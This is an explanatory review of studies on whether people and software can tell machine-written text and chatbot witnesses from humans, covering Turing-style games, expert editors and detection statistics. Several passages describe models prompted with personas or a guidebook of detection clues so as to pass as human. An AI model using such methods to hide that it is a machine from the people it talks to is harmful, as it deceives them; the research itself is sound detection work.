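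Players recognised machines 60% of the time, which Jannai and colleagues call not much higher than chance. Their overall accuracy after two minutes was 68%, so if they met people and machines equally often, they must have recognised people about 76% of the time. That overall accuracy is higher than judges achieved against LLaMA or GPT-5 after 15 minutes. But the machines of 2023 were weaker, and players could learn by playing repeatedly, so the comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of conversation length.

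Temtsin and colleagues describe another small test, in which interrogators had seven minutes and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten three-party games. The experimenter concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing. That number is the probability of exactly nine correct verdicts in ten if interrogators were guessing. They probably weren't guessing, then, but the number doesn't measure how likely the machine is to pass another test. Temtsin and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the interrogators questioned both witnesses at once, and that the experimenter gave no reason for choosing seven minutes.

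With these tests in order of length, accuracy follows no obvious pattern:

| Test | Time | Machine | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues | 2 minutes | Several language models | 68% |
| Jones and Bergen, Prolific workers | Up to 5 minutes | LLaMA with persona | 35% |
| Seven-minute test | 7 minutes | ChatGPT-4 | 90% of 10 games |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Median 12 minutes | GPT-4-Turbo, formal style | 97% |
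| Jones and Bergen, replication | 15 minutes | LLaMA with persona | 44% |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes | GPT-5.2, own persona | 47%, with 8% undecided |

The model and its prompt explain these figures better than conversation length does. Judges did well against older models and a formal style, and badly against newer models that wrote casually. Comparing only the five-minute LLaMA games with the untimed GPT-4-Turbo games could suggest that seven extra minutes raised accuracy by 62 points, but comparing the untimed games with the Finnish ones could suggest that more time makes judges worse.

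Minutes are also a poor measure of how much a judge has seen. The Finnish games were the longest in the table, but a typical judge asked only about five questions. Players had to switch between questioning one person and answering another, and every round required a rating and a written reason. Judges had plenty of time to think about each answer, but the number of answers they got from each witness was closer to the four in a five-minute chat than the 11 in a 15-minute one.

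More thinking time can help a judge invent a better question or notice a strange phrase. More exchanges allow follow-up questions and give the machine more chances to contradict itself. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving some judges five questions in five minutes, others five questions in half an hour, and the rest 30 questions in half an hour. If only the last group did better, the improvement would come from the extra exchanges. If judges with five questions also did better when they had longer to think, that would suggest judges in short tests make mistakes partly because they are rushed.

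Each conversation in the table took place in a single sitting. A chat that continues over several days could supply evidence that ten more minutes can't. The judge could ask how yesterday's job interview went, mention a storm that knocked out the power overnight, or send a message at an unusual hour and see how quickly the reply came. These clues would be less repetitive than another page of slang, and so closer to the independent evidence that the square-root rule assumes. Judges could also consult friends between sessions or return with new questions.

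Conversations that last for days might also help the machine pass as a person. Software can give a language model the full transcript before each reply, while a person may forget on Thursday what they said on Monday. Judges who expect the machine to forget what it said earlier could then mistake a forgetful person for the machine.

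## How crowdworkers, frequent users and linguists compare as readers of machine text

Extra time helps only judges who can recognise machine writing. Most research on who can do this has used finished prose, such as news articles, essays and abstracts, rather than live chats.

### Lay readers

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five texts each and asked whether a human or a machine had written each one. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes, cut off soon after 100 words. Workers who judged a mix of human texts and texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were right 58% of the time. Those whose machine texts came from its successor, GPT-3, were right 50% of the time, and they called about two thirds of the texts human although only half were. They were as confident as the first group, choosing "definitely" human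 or machine in about half of their answers.

The reasons crowdworkers gave for their judgements help explain the result. Nearly half concerned the text's form, such as spelling or tone, and a quarter concerned its content. Some workers took a spelling mistake as a sign of a person, while others took it as a sign of a machine. GPT-3 already wrote fluently, so spelling helped neither group much.

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged 7,600 dating, job and holiday rental profiles, some written by people and some by language models. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%, and neither bonuses nor feedback raised it much.

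The profiles did contain usable evidence of who had written them. Jakesch and colleagues asked other crowdworkers whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who had written it. A rule that labelled a profile as machine-written if at least a third of these workers flagged it was right 59% of the time. People who were trying to spot the machine did worse because they also relied on misleading cues. For example, they were slightly more likely to attribute a profile to a machine if it contained grammatical errors, which were more common in the human profiles. They were also more likely to judge a profile human if it mentioned family, although the machine-written profiles mentioned family just as often.

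Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict which profiles people would trust and used it to select machine-written profiles. Readers judged 66% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 52% of the real ones. With equal numbers of each, readers would have been right 43% of the time.

A newer study, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), reaches the same pessimistic conclusion on weaker evidence. In it, 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about news fragments, most of which were written by six language models. Participants rated the fragments on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Their average ratings for human and machine fragments did not differ significantly, and the average for each model was close to the middle of the scale.

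However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which leaves only about 46 judgements of human news, probably too few to distinguish 55% accuracy from chance. The models were also old by 2026; the newest was GPT-4o. Loth and colleagues write that each participant rated at least five fragments, but 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is about two each. This mismatch makes it hard to trust their finding that accuracy rises over the first 15 to 20 fragments and falls after about 30.

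Lay readers sometimes do better than chance. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues showed 214 participants texts from a set of 500 in ten genres, with half the texts written by humans. The participants were right about 59% of the time, and found structured, factual texts easier to judge than more complex genres. Together with the 61% accuracy on Reddit threads, this suggests that ordinary readers have a little skill at detecting undisguised machine text, but too little to make a single verdict reliable.

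### Five frequent users

A small group did much better in an experiment that Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) describe in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. The researchers took 150 non-fiction articles from American publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, they had a language model write an article with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Most of the 300 articles were 500 to 1,000 words long. Readers didn't see the titles, so they couldn't easily match the two versions. They labelled each article human or machine, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted clues and wrote a paragraph explaining their verdict.

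Russell and colleagues started with five freelancers, who each read the same 60 articles. Four had used language models a few times at most, or only for tasks other than writing. These four caught 57% of the machine articles but also wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is barely better than guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5. The fifth edited model-written text every day and made only two mistakes.

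To find more readers like the fifth, Russell and colleagues recruited ten people who frequently used language models, had edited their output and had a professional background in writing or editing. They first judged five articles that had fooled most of the original readers. The five recruits who got at least four right went on to the rest of the 60 articles, and four of them reached the required 90% accuracy. These four and the original editor became the five "experts" who read the remaining 240 articles. None received training or feedback.

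The table shows how many of the 30 machine articles in each batch the experts caught, followed by their results over all 300 articles:

| Articles | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 29 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 24 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 30 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| o1-pro | 29 | 27 | 5 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
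| o1-pro, humanised | 27 | 26 | 0 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| True positive rate (machine articles caught) | 96.7% | 88.0% | 59.3% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| False positive rate (human articles flagged) | 6.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 88.0% | 78.7% | 95.7% | 96.0% | 99.7% |

For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o rewrote its own articles sentence by sentence. It also used the names of real people from the human-written versions, because the readers had learnt to distrust invented experts. Neither change helped the articles pass as human-written. The readers mentioned overused vocabulary even more often than before, perhaps because the paraphrasing added more of it.

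To make the humanised batch harder to detect, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for and compiled the answers into a guidebook. They gave it to o1-pro, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering, and told it to write articles that would get past a reader who followed the guidebook. Four of the five experts still caught at least 26 of the 30 articles each. But the humanised articles made the experts less certain, and Reader 1 wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles in that batch, after only three such errors in the previous 120.

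Reader 3, who had qualified with 54 correct verdicts out of 60, judged all 30 humanised articles to be human-written. Two thirds of this reader's explanations for the ordinary o1-pro articles mentioned formality. The reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both in the humanised articles. Interrogators in the live tests also mistook models with slangy personas for people, so experience with machine text doesn't always protect a judge from this mistake.

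### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. They knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the four inexperienced readers suspected any fancy or unusual word. In about a third of their explanations, the experts mentioned sentence structure, such as lists of exactly three items or the pattern "not only … but also". They also mentioned grammar (25%), lack of originality (24%) and quotations (22%).

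Readers who haven't seen many machine-written articles can easily miss some of the clues. Models made every expert in an article speak in the same polished voice, and they tended to write "notes" or "explains" where human journalists wrote "says". Only Reader 1 noticed the names of the people quoted, which look ordinary in a single article. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

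The experts also correctly treated grammatical errors as a sign of human writing, while inexperienced readers expected machines to make more of them. A professional editor can recognize these errors, but the rules of editing don't cover whether human or machine writing has more of them.

### How much of the success came from voting

By majority vote, the five experts misclassified only one of the 300 articles, judging an o1-pro article to be human. A majority vote can be much more accurate than the people voting, so the experts were not necessarily this accurate individually.

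A vote of five is wrong only if at least three readers are wrong. Suppose that each reader is right 93% of the time and that their errors are independent. Ten combinations of three readers could be wrong together, five combinations of four, and one of all five. The chance of a wrong vote is therefore:

10 × 0.07³ × 0.93² + 5 × 0.07⁴ × 0.93 + 0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0031

That is about one text in 325.

The experts' measured accuracy was slightly lower, averaging 90.7%, with 140 errors in 1,500 individual verdicts. At that accuracy, the same formula gives one wrong vote in about 140 texts, or about two in 300. But the average spreads Reader 3's errors equally across all five readers. Using each reader's own error rates for the human and machine articles in each batch gives 1.3 expected wrong votes, close to the one wrong vote that occurred.

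| Accuracy of each reader | Accuracy of a vote of five |
|---|---|
| 45% | 41% |
| 52.5% | 55% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 79% | 93% |
| 90.7% | 99.3% |
| 93% | 99.7% |

The four inexperienced readers averaged 52.5%, so a vote of five such people would hardly help. Voting lowers accuracy if most readers follow the same misleading cue, as people did with the profiles that mentioned family.

Russell and colleagues' five experts relied on different cues, which makes their errors more independent. One concentrated on how natural the quotations sounded and another on how well the article flowed. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when the three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure all found too little to object to. If all five had learnt from the same list of suspicious words, they would probably have shared more mistakes.

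An interrogator in a live test usually decides alone, so the 91% average is a better guide to what one experienced judge might achieve than the 99.7% reached by voting.

### What five people can show

Five readers are enough to show that some people can reliably detect undisguised machine-written articles. A person guessing would have almost no chance of getting 54 out of 60 right, and the experts averaged 90% on the 240 articles they read after qualifying. Those later articles are the fairer measure because four of the five experts were chosen for their high scores on the first batch.

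It is much less certain that frequent use of language models produces this skill. Of the ten frequent users Russell and colleagues recruited, six didn't qualify. Five of the six failed after judging only five unusually difficult articles, so some of them might have done well on the full set. But the claim in the paper's title that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing "are accurate and robust detectors" applies only to the few who passed the tests.

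Including the original editor, five of the 11 people who used models heavily for writing became experts, compared with none of the other four. If heavy use made no difference, all five experts would still come from the larger group about 15% of the time. Perceptive editors may also be more likely to take jobs cleaning up machine text. A stronger study would give the same 60 articles to a hundred frequent users and a hundred infrequent ones and report everyone's score.

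One of the four inexperienced readers used several chatbots every day, but worked in finance and operations and didn't use them for writing. The other three had worked as writers or editors but had rarely or never used a language model. Neither heavy chatbot use nor a writing job was enough by itself to make these readers good at detecting machine text, although four people are too few to establish a rule.

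### Linguists and translators

*Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?* (Casal and Kessler, 2023) tested 72 reviewers from the editorial boards of leading applied linguistics journals. Each reviewer judged four applied linguistics research abstracts, drawn from a set of four human-written and four machine-written ones. The reviewers correctly identified 44% of the human abstracts and 34% of the machine ones, an average of 38.9%.

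This figure is below 50%, but it may be no worse than guessing, because reviewers could also answer "not sure", which Casal and Kessler counted as an error. If 22% of the answers had been "not sure", guessing on the rest would have given 38.9%. The result shows that the linguists weren't reliable, but not that they were systematically misled.

The spread of scores shows whether this average hides any excellent detectors:

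| Abstracts identified correctly | Reviewers | Expected if all had the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

The last column assumes that every reviewer had a 40% chance of judging each abstract correctly. It fits the actual scores closely, so there is no sign of a skilled minority. A group like Russell and colleagues' experts would have produced several perfect scores.

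Casal and Kessler interviewed seven of the reviewers, who most often based their verdicts on coherence. They attributed smooth, well-connected writing to people and disjointed writing to the machine, and were right in two of nine cases. They also took specific details, such as the name of a university, as a sign of human writing, and were right in two of seven cases. These details were misleading because Casal and Kessler had the chatbot summarise each section of the real article before it wrote the abstract, which gave it specific facts to include.

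The machine abstracts date from March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, so even a reviewer who had tried the chatbot immediately would have had little time to learn to recognize its writing. The study therefore tests linguists with almost no experience of machine text, and linguists today might do better.

Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, tested 69 professional translators in Milan in December 2024, when they had had two years to get used to chatbots. The translators read three short stories in Italian, one by the novelist Alberto Moravia and two by GPT-4o. They were told only that none, some or all of the stories might be machine-written, and they scored each one from 0 (human) to 10 (machine).

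Of the 68 translators who completed the scoring, 11 clearly distinguished Moravia from the machine and identified both correctly. Another nine saw an equally clear difference but mistook each for the other. Farrell calculates that at least 11 translators would be right by guessing only about 2.5% of the time, and concludes that the 11 had real analytical skill.

That conclusion depends on Farrell's doubtful assumption that half of all guessers would think the three stories had the same kind of author. Only three translators thought so. A guesser who expects a mixture has a one-in-three chance of picking the odd story out, and a one-in-two chance of correctly saying whether a human or a machine wrote it. Among 68 such guessers, about 11 would label all three stories correctly and about 11 would label all three incorrectly, which is close to the actual counts of 11 and nine. Translators who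 gave uncertain scores couldn't qualify by luck, so a few translators may have had real skill, but the experiment doesn't show which ones.

The translators' years of experience, age and education made no significant difference to their success. The comments of those who were right may still be useful to other readers. They noticed sentences of monotonously similar length and events that contradicted one another. Several also noticed English habits in the Italian, which translators are well placed to spot, such as writing "his desk" where an Italian would normally write "the desk". Emotional tone or correct grammar misled other translators.

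### Teachers, reviewers, clinicians and poets

Professionals in other fields have mostly done no better. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise machine-made text, images or voices. Seventeen of them concluded that people could not do so reliably. These are some of the studies in which professionals read text:

| Readers | Material | Number of readers | Result |
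|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | Academic excerpts in the style of German theses | 63 | Recognised 57% of machine texts and 64% of human ones |
| Mental health clinicians | Advice on readers' problems | 45 | Could not tell machine from expert |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Full research manuscripts | 20 | 54% correct |
| Medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 17 | 56% correct |
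| Instructors of English as a second language | Translations into Arabic | 20 | 28% correct |
| Physical therapy admissions raters | Personal statements | 2 | 97% and 99% correct |
| Expert poets | Poems | 2 | Both identified the machine's poem |

The surgeons did not do well, even though they had professional knowledge and read manuscripts of about 2,500 words, more than three times as long as Russell and colleagues' articles. A surgeon who reviews a manuscript normally checks whether the operation makes sense and the results support the conclusion. A model can get those things right and still write in a recognisable way that the surgeon has no reason to notice.

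The language instructors' 28% suggests that they noticed a difference and misinterpreted it. Perhaps they expected machine translation to be clumsy and took the smoother version for a person's work, as the linguists did with coherent abstracts. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), an earlier survey of detection methods, cites a study in which teachers of English as a second language did better. They judged 61% of essays correctly, and somewhat more after a little practice.

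The two physical therapy raters are an exception. They read the same kind of document as the medical school readers but scored over 40 points higher, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. Admissions experience alone can't explain the gap. The physical therapy raters may have known more about how chatbots write, or the machine statements may have been easier to spot. The two poets' results are weaker evidence, because if each poet simply chose between two poems, both would be right by luck a quarter of the time.

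Ramos's method would miss successes like these because it calculates uncertainty from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. With two readers, even a perfect score gives a range from 34% to 100%, so the physical therapy raters don't count as better than chance. No study with fewer than four readers could pass this test. The method is reasonable for estimating how well a whole profession would do, since two raters may be unusual, but it is a poor way to find out whether any skilled individuals exist. The review also leaves out Russell and colleagues' experiment, in which a handful of people each read many texts and clearly beat chance.

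### Exposure to machine prose

These results suggest that readers have to read a lot of machine prose to learn to recognize it. A linguist or surgeon knows how a good abstract or a sensible study should look, but models have become good at producing both. The most useful clues are either habits that show only across many texts, such as the recurring name Emily, or counterintuitive signs, such as flawless grammar.

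Native-speaking AI researchers who study machine text also detect it well. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 researchers and students, all experienced with machine text, to read nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages. Six were undergraduates who had spent a year or two on detection research. Average accuracy was 88%, and five readers who compared human answers on a Chinese question-and-answer site with GPT-4o's were each right at least 99% of the time.

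Most of these tasks were easier than Russell and colleagues', because readers saw a human and a machine text side by side and only had to choose between them. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for conversation length, 88% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts. In some tasks, readers also saw labelled examples first. Most datasets had only one or two readers, so differences between languages may be due to the individual readers.

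Wang and colleagues' readers found that human texts contained more specific names, dates and places, and more references to local culture. The linguists had also relied on specific details, but doing so led them astray. A chatbot given only a headline tends to write in generalities, but it can include specific details if given the whole article. An experienced reader therefore also has to consider what information the chatbot probably had.

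Experience using language models is not enough by itself to make people reliable at detecting machine text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, all of whom had used language models. Most had or were working towards a doctorate, and 71% said they had a good or in-depth understanding of such models. Participants couldn't reliably tell which abstracts from their own field a small Llama model had written or edited, although they were very confident.

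The length of the texts may explain part of the contrast with Russell and colleagues' experts. The instructions asked for abstracts of 150 to 200 words, about a quarter of the length of a typical article those experts read. If the square-root rule applied to words as well as to exchanges, a reader who was right 91% of the time about the articles would be right about 75% of the time about the abstracts. Abstracts also follow a strict pattern, which leaves people less room to write in their own style. Some of the abstracts were even harder to judge because a model had only edited a human's text.

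Short, informal messages are even harder to judge, and they are more like live chat. In Wang and colleagues' study, a student judged 900 tweets in Arabic dialects one at a time and was right 50% of the time. In Levantine Arabic, the student recognised only 15% of GPT-4o's tweets as machine-written. Arabic news was much easier: accuracy was 93% on one set of pairs and 100% on another. These results make it doubtful that skill at reading articles carries over to live chat.

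### Newer models and imitated styles

The newest model that Russell and colleagues' experts faced was o1-pro, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the experts' skill may be outdated. Four of them caught nearly everything from o1-pro without having seen its writing before, so their knowledge carried over to at least one new model, but Reader 3's did not.

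Prose by 2026 models still differs from human prose in ways that a skilled reader can detect. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models one document at a time and asked who had written it, without examples or access to the web. Across more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Accuracy was almost as high on stories from after the models' training, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers.

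The models' explanations mostly cited traits that earlier studies of AI writing had described, so some of the experts' clues probably still work. People may still not be able to match these scores, because models are trained on far more text than any editor has read. Models have also only recently become good at this. GPT-4o, which Desai and colleagues tested on a smaller sample, judged the prose correctly only 55% of the time, roughly as often as a lay reader.

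Imitating a particular author could remove some of these clues, but simply asking a model to do so may achieve little. One of the two machine stories in Farrell's experiment was meant to be in the style of the Italian thriller writer Giorgio Faletti. The translators rated it 5.6 out of 10 on average for seeming artificial, against 4.2 for the story without a named author, and nobody recognised Faletti's style. The stories differed in other ways, so the request may not have caused the higher score, but it evidently didn't make the story convincing.

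Training a model on suitable examples seems to disguise it better than a prompt does. One reader in Wang and colleagues' study compared Italian news with articles by three models, and was right every time for GPT-4o, almost every time for the largest Llama model, but only 88% of the time for Anita, a small Llama model with extra training in Italian. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the imitation that most often fooled a person's acquaintances was a model trained on that person's messages. A model trained on an author's books might therefore lose many of the stock phrases that frequent users look for, although a reader who knew the author well could still notice its mistakes.

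## Whether AI researchers and skilled questioners do better in live conversation

Someone who can spot machine-written articles has much less text to judge in a chat. Russell and colleagues' five experts were right 91% of the time about articles of 500 to 1,000 words. A witness in a five-minute three-party game sends about four replies. If each reply is ten words long, the judge sees 40 words from the machine, about a twentieth of a typical article. By the square-root rule, 91% accuracy would fall to about 62% for a single witness. Comparing the machine with the human witness would raise it to about 67%.

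Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that chat messages contain the same clues as articles, only fewer of them. Some of those clues, such as a quoted expert called Emily, are unlikely to appear in four lines of small talk. *Inverse Turing Bench*, by Hager, Rathi and colleagues, tests vocabulary, the clue that the article experts mentioned most. A simple program that learnt how often human and machine witnesses used each word could tell them apart in only 47% of pairs of conversations, no better than guessing. A small language model that also took account of context, and had the whole dialogue to work with, reached 78% after similar training, so the conversations did contain patterns that the word counts missed.

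A persona prompt also removes the usual chatbot style that the article experts had learnt to recognise. The persona's slang may even help the model pass as human, as casual writing did with the one expert who accepted all 30 humanised articles as human-written.

A live judge can choose the questions, which favours a different kind of expertise. An editor's skill at judging prose is of little use on a five-word message, but an AI researcher may know a question that would expose the model.

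### The missing test of AI researchers

A fair test would have a group of AI researchers and a group of lay judges question the same capable model, with a good persona prompt, under the same conditions. Nobody appears to have run one, and Jones and Bergen still listed it as future work in May 2026.

The existing evidence is only loosely related to this question. Computer scientists judged the Loebner Prize, but its programs were too weak to challenge them. Most of the judges in Shi and colleagues' experiment were computer science students, and those with more experience of AI did better, but they were all trying to recognise an acquaintance. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes newer tests with answers by GPT-4 and GPT-5, but its human judges were Prolific workers who read ready-made answers and could not question a live partner.

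### The Turing Hotel

A small Italian experiment, reported in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a live test of specialists. It brought together 17 people and 19 chatbots on an online platform, and 13 of the people gave computing and digital technologies as their field. The software put participants into chat rooms in groups of four, hid their names, and gave them three minutes to talk about anything they liked. Each participant then had to say which of the others were human, without knowing how many humans were in the room.

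The human judges' overall accuracy was 72%. Di Maio and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 12.5%. They say an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, and with three partners to classify, there are eight possible answers. But they also report that only half of the partners whom judges called human were human. Judges who got the whole room right 72% of the time would hardly have made so many mistakes. The 72% is more likely the share of individual partners that judges classified correctly, in which case guessing would give 50%.

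The judges recognised 66% of the real humans. Together, the three figures imply results like these for every 100 partners:

| Partner | Judged human | Judged machine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 humans | 18 | 10 |
| 72 machines | 18 | 54 |

That makes 72 correct verdicts, the same number a judge would have got by calling everyone a machine, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of the judges' skill. They did show some skill, judging 66% of the humans to be human but only 25% of the machines. With equal numbers of humans and machines, their accuracy would have been about 70%.

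These machines should have been fairly easy to detect. They ran on four small open models, and Di Maio and colleagues deliberately gave them general prompts that did not mention the game. The published examples all begin by telling the model that it is an AI assistant. One adds "You are lazy." Another describes a 62-year-old librarian with a formal tone who should provide "well-structured summaries, timelines, and references", a style poorly suited to a three-minute group chat.

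People averaged 5.3 words per message, and the machines averaged more than three times that. The machines also sent about three and a half times as many messages each, so a typical machine wrote at least ten times as much text as a typical person. Length was probably a strong clue, but it can't have been the only one, because one model's messages were about twice as long as those of the other three, yet judges didn't find it the easiest to detect.

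Spelling errors match the detection results better. People made about twice as many as the models did. Qwen2.5-14B made the most errors of any model and was the hardest to detect, at 64% accuracy, while gpt-oss-20b made the fewest and was the easiest, at 74%. With only four models, this could be a coincidence.

The experiment provides no evidence that people in computing are unusually good judges. They averaged 73% accuracy, but they were compared with only four people from three other fields, who scored between 50% and 80%. "Computing" also covers people who have never worked on a language model. Di Maio and colleagues asked participants about their experience with AI, but compared accuracy only by field. Lay judges have done at least as well against a model that wasn't given a persona. Undergraduates at UC San Diego picked the human over GPT-4o in 83% of such games, which is equivalent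 to about 75% accuracy when judging one witness at a time.

### Judges with a winning record

In their paper on the Turing Game, Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues propose choosing judges by how well they did in earlier games, whatever their profession (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They argue that earlier tests all assumed an average judge, and that a machine should instead face people who have proved they can tell machines from humans.

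In one online game, two people and a chatbot share a chat with no time limit. Each person tries to identify the chatbot, and the two win only if both are right. If both guessed at random, they would win a quarter of the time. They won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss. One person was right in some of the lost games, so the average player's accuracy was between 76% and 88%. These figures exclude the games in which players gave up, which were about a quarter of the total and probably harder.

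Lewandowski and colleagues give each player a strength score, which counts recent games most:

strength = (wins + 11) / (losses + 11)

A player with 20 recent wins and 5 losses scores 31/16, or about 1.9. A player with equal wins and losses scores 1. To rate a chatbot, the researchers weight each game by subtracting 1 from each player's score and multiplying the two results. If either player has a score of 1 or less, the game doesn't count.

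One chatbot, AllTalker, won 24.7% of its games before weighting and 11.7% after, so it fooled strong pairs about half as often as it fooled the whole group of players. This is the most direct evidence that some live judges are much better than others, but there are several reasons to be cautious.

Good judges were selected at the same time as the chatbots were rated. If a player's score included the game it was used to weight, the calculation would favour games that the humans had won. There were only three chatbots, and one person had played 79 games, so a strong player may have learnt to recognise the chatbot AllTalker. A high score can also reflect a talent for seeming human, since players win only if their human partner recognises them as human.

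The chatbots also had to cope with a group conversation. One prompt described a 23-year-old economics student from Manhattan and told the model to decide when a message needed an answer. Speaking out of turn may reveal a machine even to judges who don't ask clever questions. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the models of the time couldn't yet manage a discussion with several people.

Their proposal is still good if experimenters keep the two stages apart, finding strong judges with one set of machines and then testing them with another. Players who had only been lucky, or who knew one chatbot well, would fall back towards the average.

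### Questions and correct verdicts

Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in most of the UC San Diego games. Interrogators asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and in 13% they checked whether it knew about its situation, such as the weather outside or the layout of the game. They were most accurate when they sent nonsense or tried to make the witness abandon its instructions, though both approaches were rarer.

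Similarly, interrogators most often cited a witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict, but verdicts based on how the witness handled questions were among the most accurate. One interrogator, for instance, noticed that a witness always answered with another question. Many interrogators couldn't explain their verdict beyond a feeling that it was right.

Skilled interrogators may have been the ones who thought of sending strange messages, as Jones and Bergen warn, so teaching other people to send them might not help. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that one interrogator in ten is skilled and right 70% of the time, while the others are right 40% of the time. The skilled ones send a strange message in half of their games, and the others in one in 20. Interrogators would then be right in 56% of the games with a strange message and 42% of the rest,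 even if the messages made no difference.

The student interrogators asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the Prolific workers asked more about emotions and more often invited the witness to say something taboo. But with every strategy except one, the students were more accurate than the Prolific workers who used it. Jones and Bergen take this to mean that the students did better whatever they asked. The students may have followed up or interpreted the answers better.

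An interrogator who already suspects that one witness is a machine may also send it nonsense to confirm the suspicion. The strange message would then be a result of the detection rather than its cause.

Even if the messages do help, beginners might not benefit from learning to send them, because they would still have to interpret the reply. A person who receives a line of random letters may ask what it means, send some back or ignore it, and a model can do any of these. Attempts to override a model's instructions also go out of date as developers train their models to resist them, which may be partly why they worked poorly in Shi and colleagues' experiment. To find out whether the technique can be taught, experimenters would have to teach it to randomly chosen interrogators and compare them with the rest.

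### Reading someone else's conversation

People who judge transcripts did not ask the questions themselves, so their results can show how much depends on interpreting the answers. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues had 109 psychology undergraduates each judge 50 transcripts, drawn from 500 conversations in the public online test described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. Half of the witnesses were human.

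The original interrogators were right in 64.8% of these conversations, but the readers were right in only 48.6%. The readers recognised 58% of the humans, which means they also took about 61% of the machines for human. The most convincing version of GPT-4 passed as human in about half of its live games in the sample, but 78% of the time with readers.

Asking the questions may therefore give a judge a large advantage, but the interrogators and students also differed in other ways. The interrogators were volunteers from social media, while the students took part for course credit and had to judge 50 transcripts. Interrogators could also notice how quickly a witness replied. The gap might shrink or disappear if similar people filled both roles.

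The readers were about as good as the interrogators at recognising humans and ELIZA and did worse only with the GPT witnesses, which suggests that live contact helps specifically with language models. If the readers had just been careless, they should have missed ELIZA more often too.

Readers were less accurate with longer transcripts, probably because interrogators stopped early when a witness gave itself away, so short transcripts more often contained a decisive answer.

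Neither the readers' knowledge of language models nor their use of chatbots was detectably related to their accuracy. Few psychology undergraduates are likely to have chosen the highest answer on the knowledge scale, "I conduct research with them". The readers improved slightly as they went on, although nobody told them whether they were right. Many said they first looked for formal language or perfect grammar and later became suspicious of forced slang and excessive informality. Frequent users of chatbots might need to make the same change, because informality can be a sign of a machine when the model has a persona prompt.

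Rathi and colleagues also tried two statistical methods on the transcripts. The first measures how probable a witness's words are according to a small language model, because machines tend to choose more predictable words than people do. It was right 62% of the time overall, but only 47% for the best GPT-4 witness, whose words were about as predictable as a person's. The second measures how much less probable the text becomes after small changes, and it was right 69% of the time. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each cut-off to fit the same 500 transcripts they tested it on. Even so, the text evidently contained differences that the student readers had missed.

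### Better judges of the same transcripts

*Inverse Turing Bench* provides stronger evidence of this from more recent conversations. Its automated judges had to pick the human witness in each of the 557 pairs of transcripts from UC San Diego. Hager and colleagues had left out the shortest conversations, and the original interrogators had correctly picked the human in 55% of the remaining pairs.

GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, classified 89% of the witnesses correctly from their messages alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 classified 78% correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%. The interrogators' conversations therefore contained enough evidence to identify the machine far more often than the interrogators did.

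The persona prompt made a great difference to the language models as well as to the people:

| Judge | All 557 pairs | 286 pairs without a persona | 271 pairs with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |

A careful reader could apparently have identified nearly every machine that had no persona. When the machines had personas, Claude did only slightly better than chance at identifying them, though it wasn't misled as often as the interrogators were. GPTZero did about as well with personas as without.

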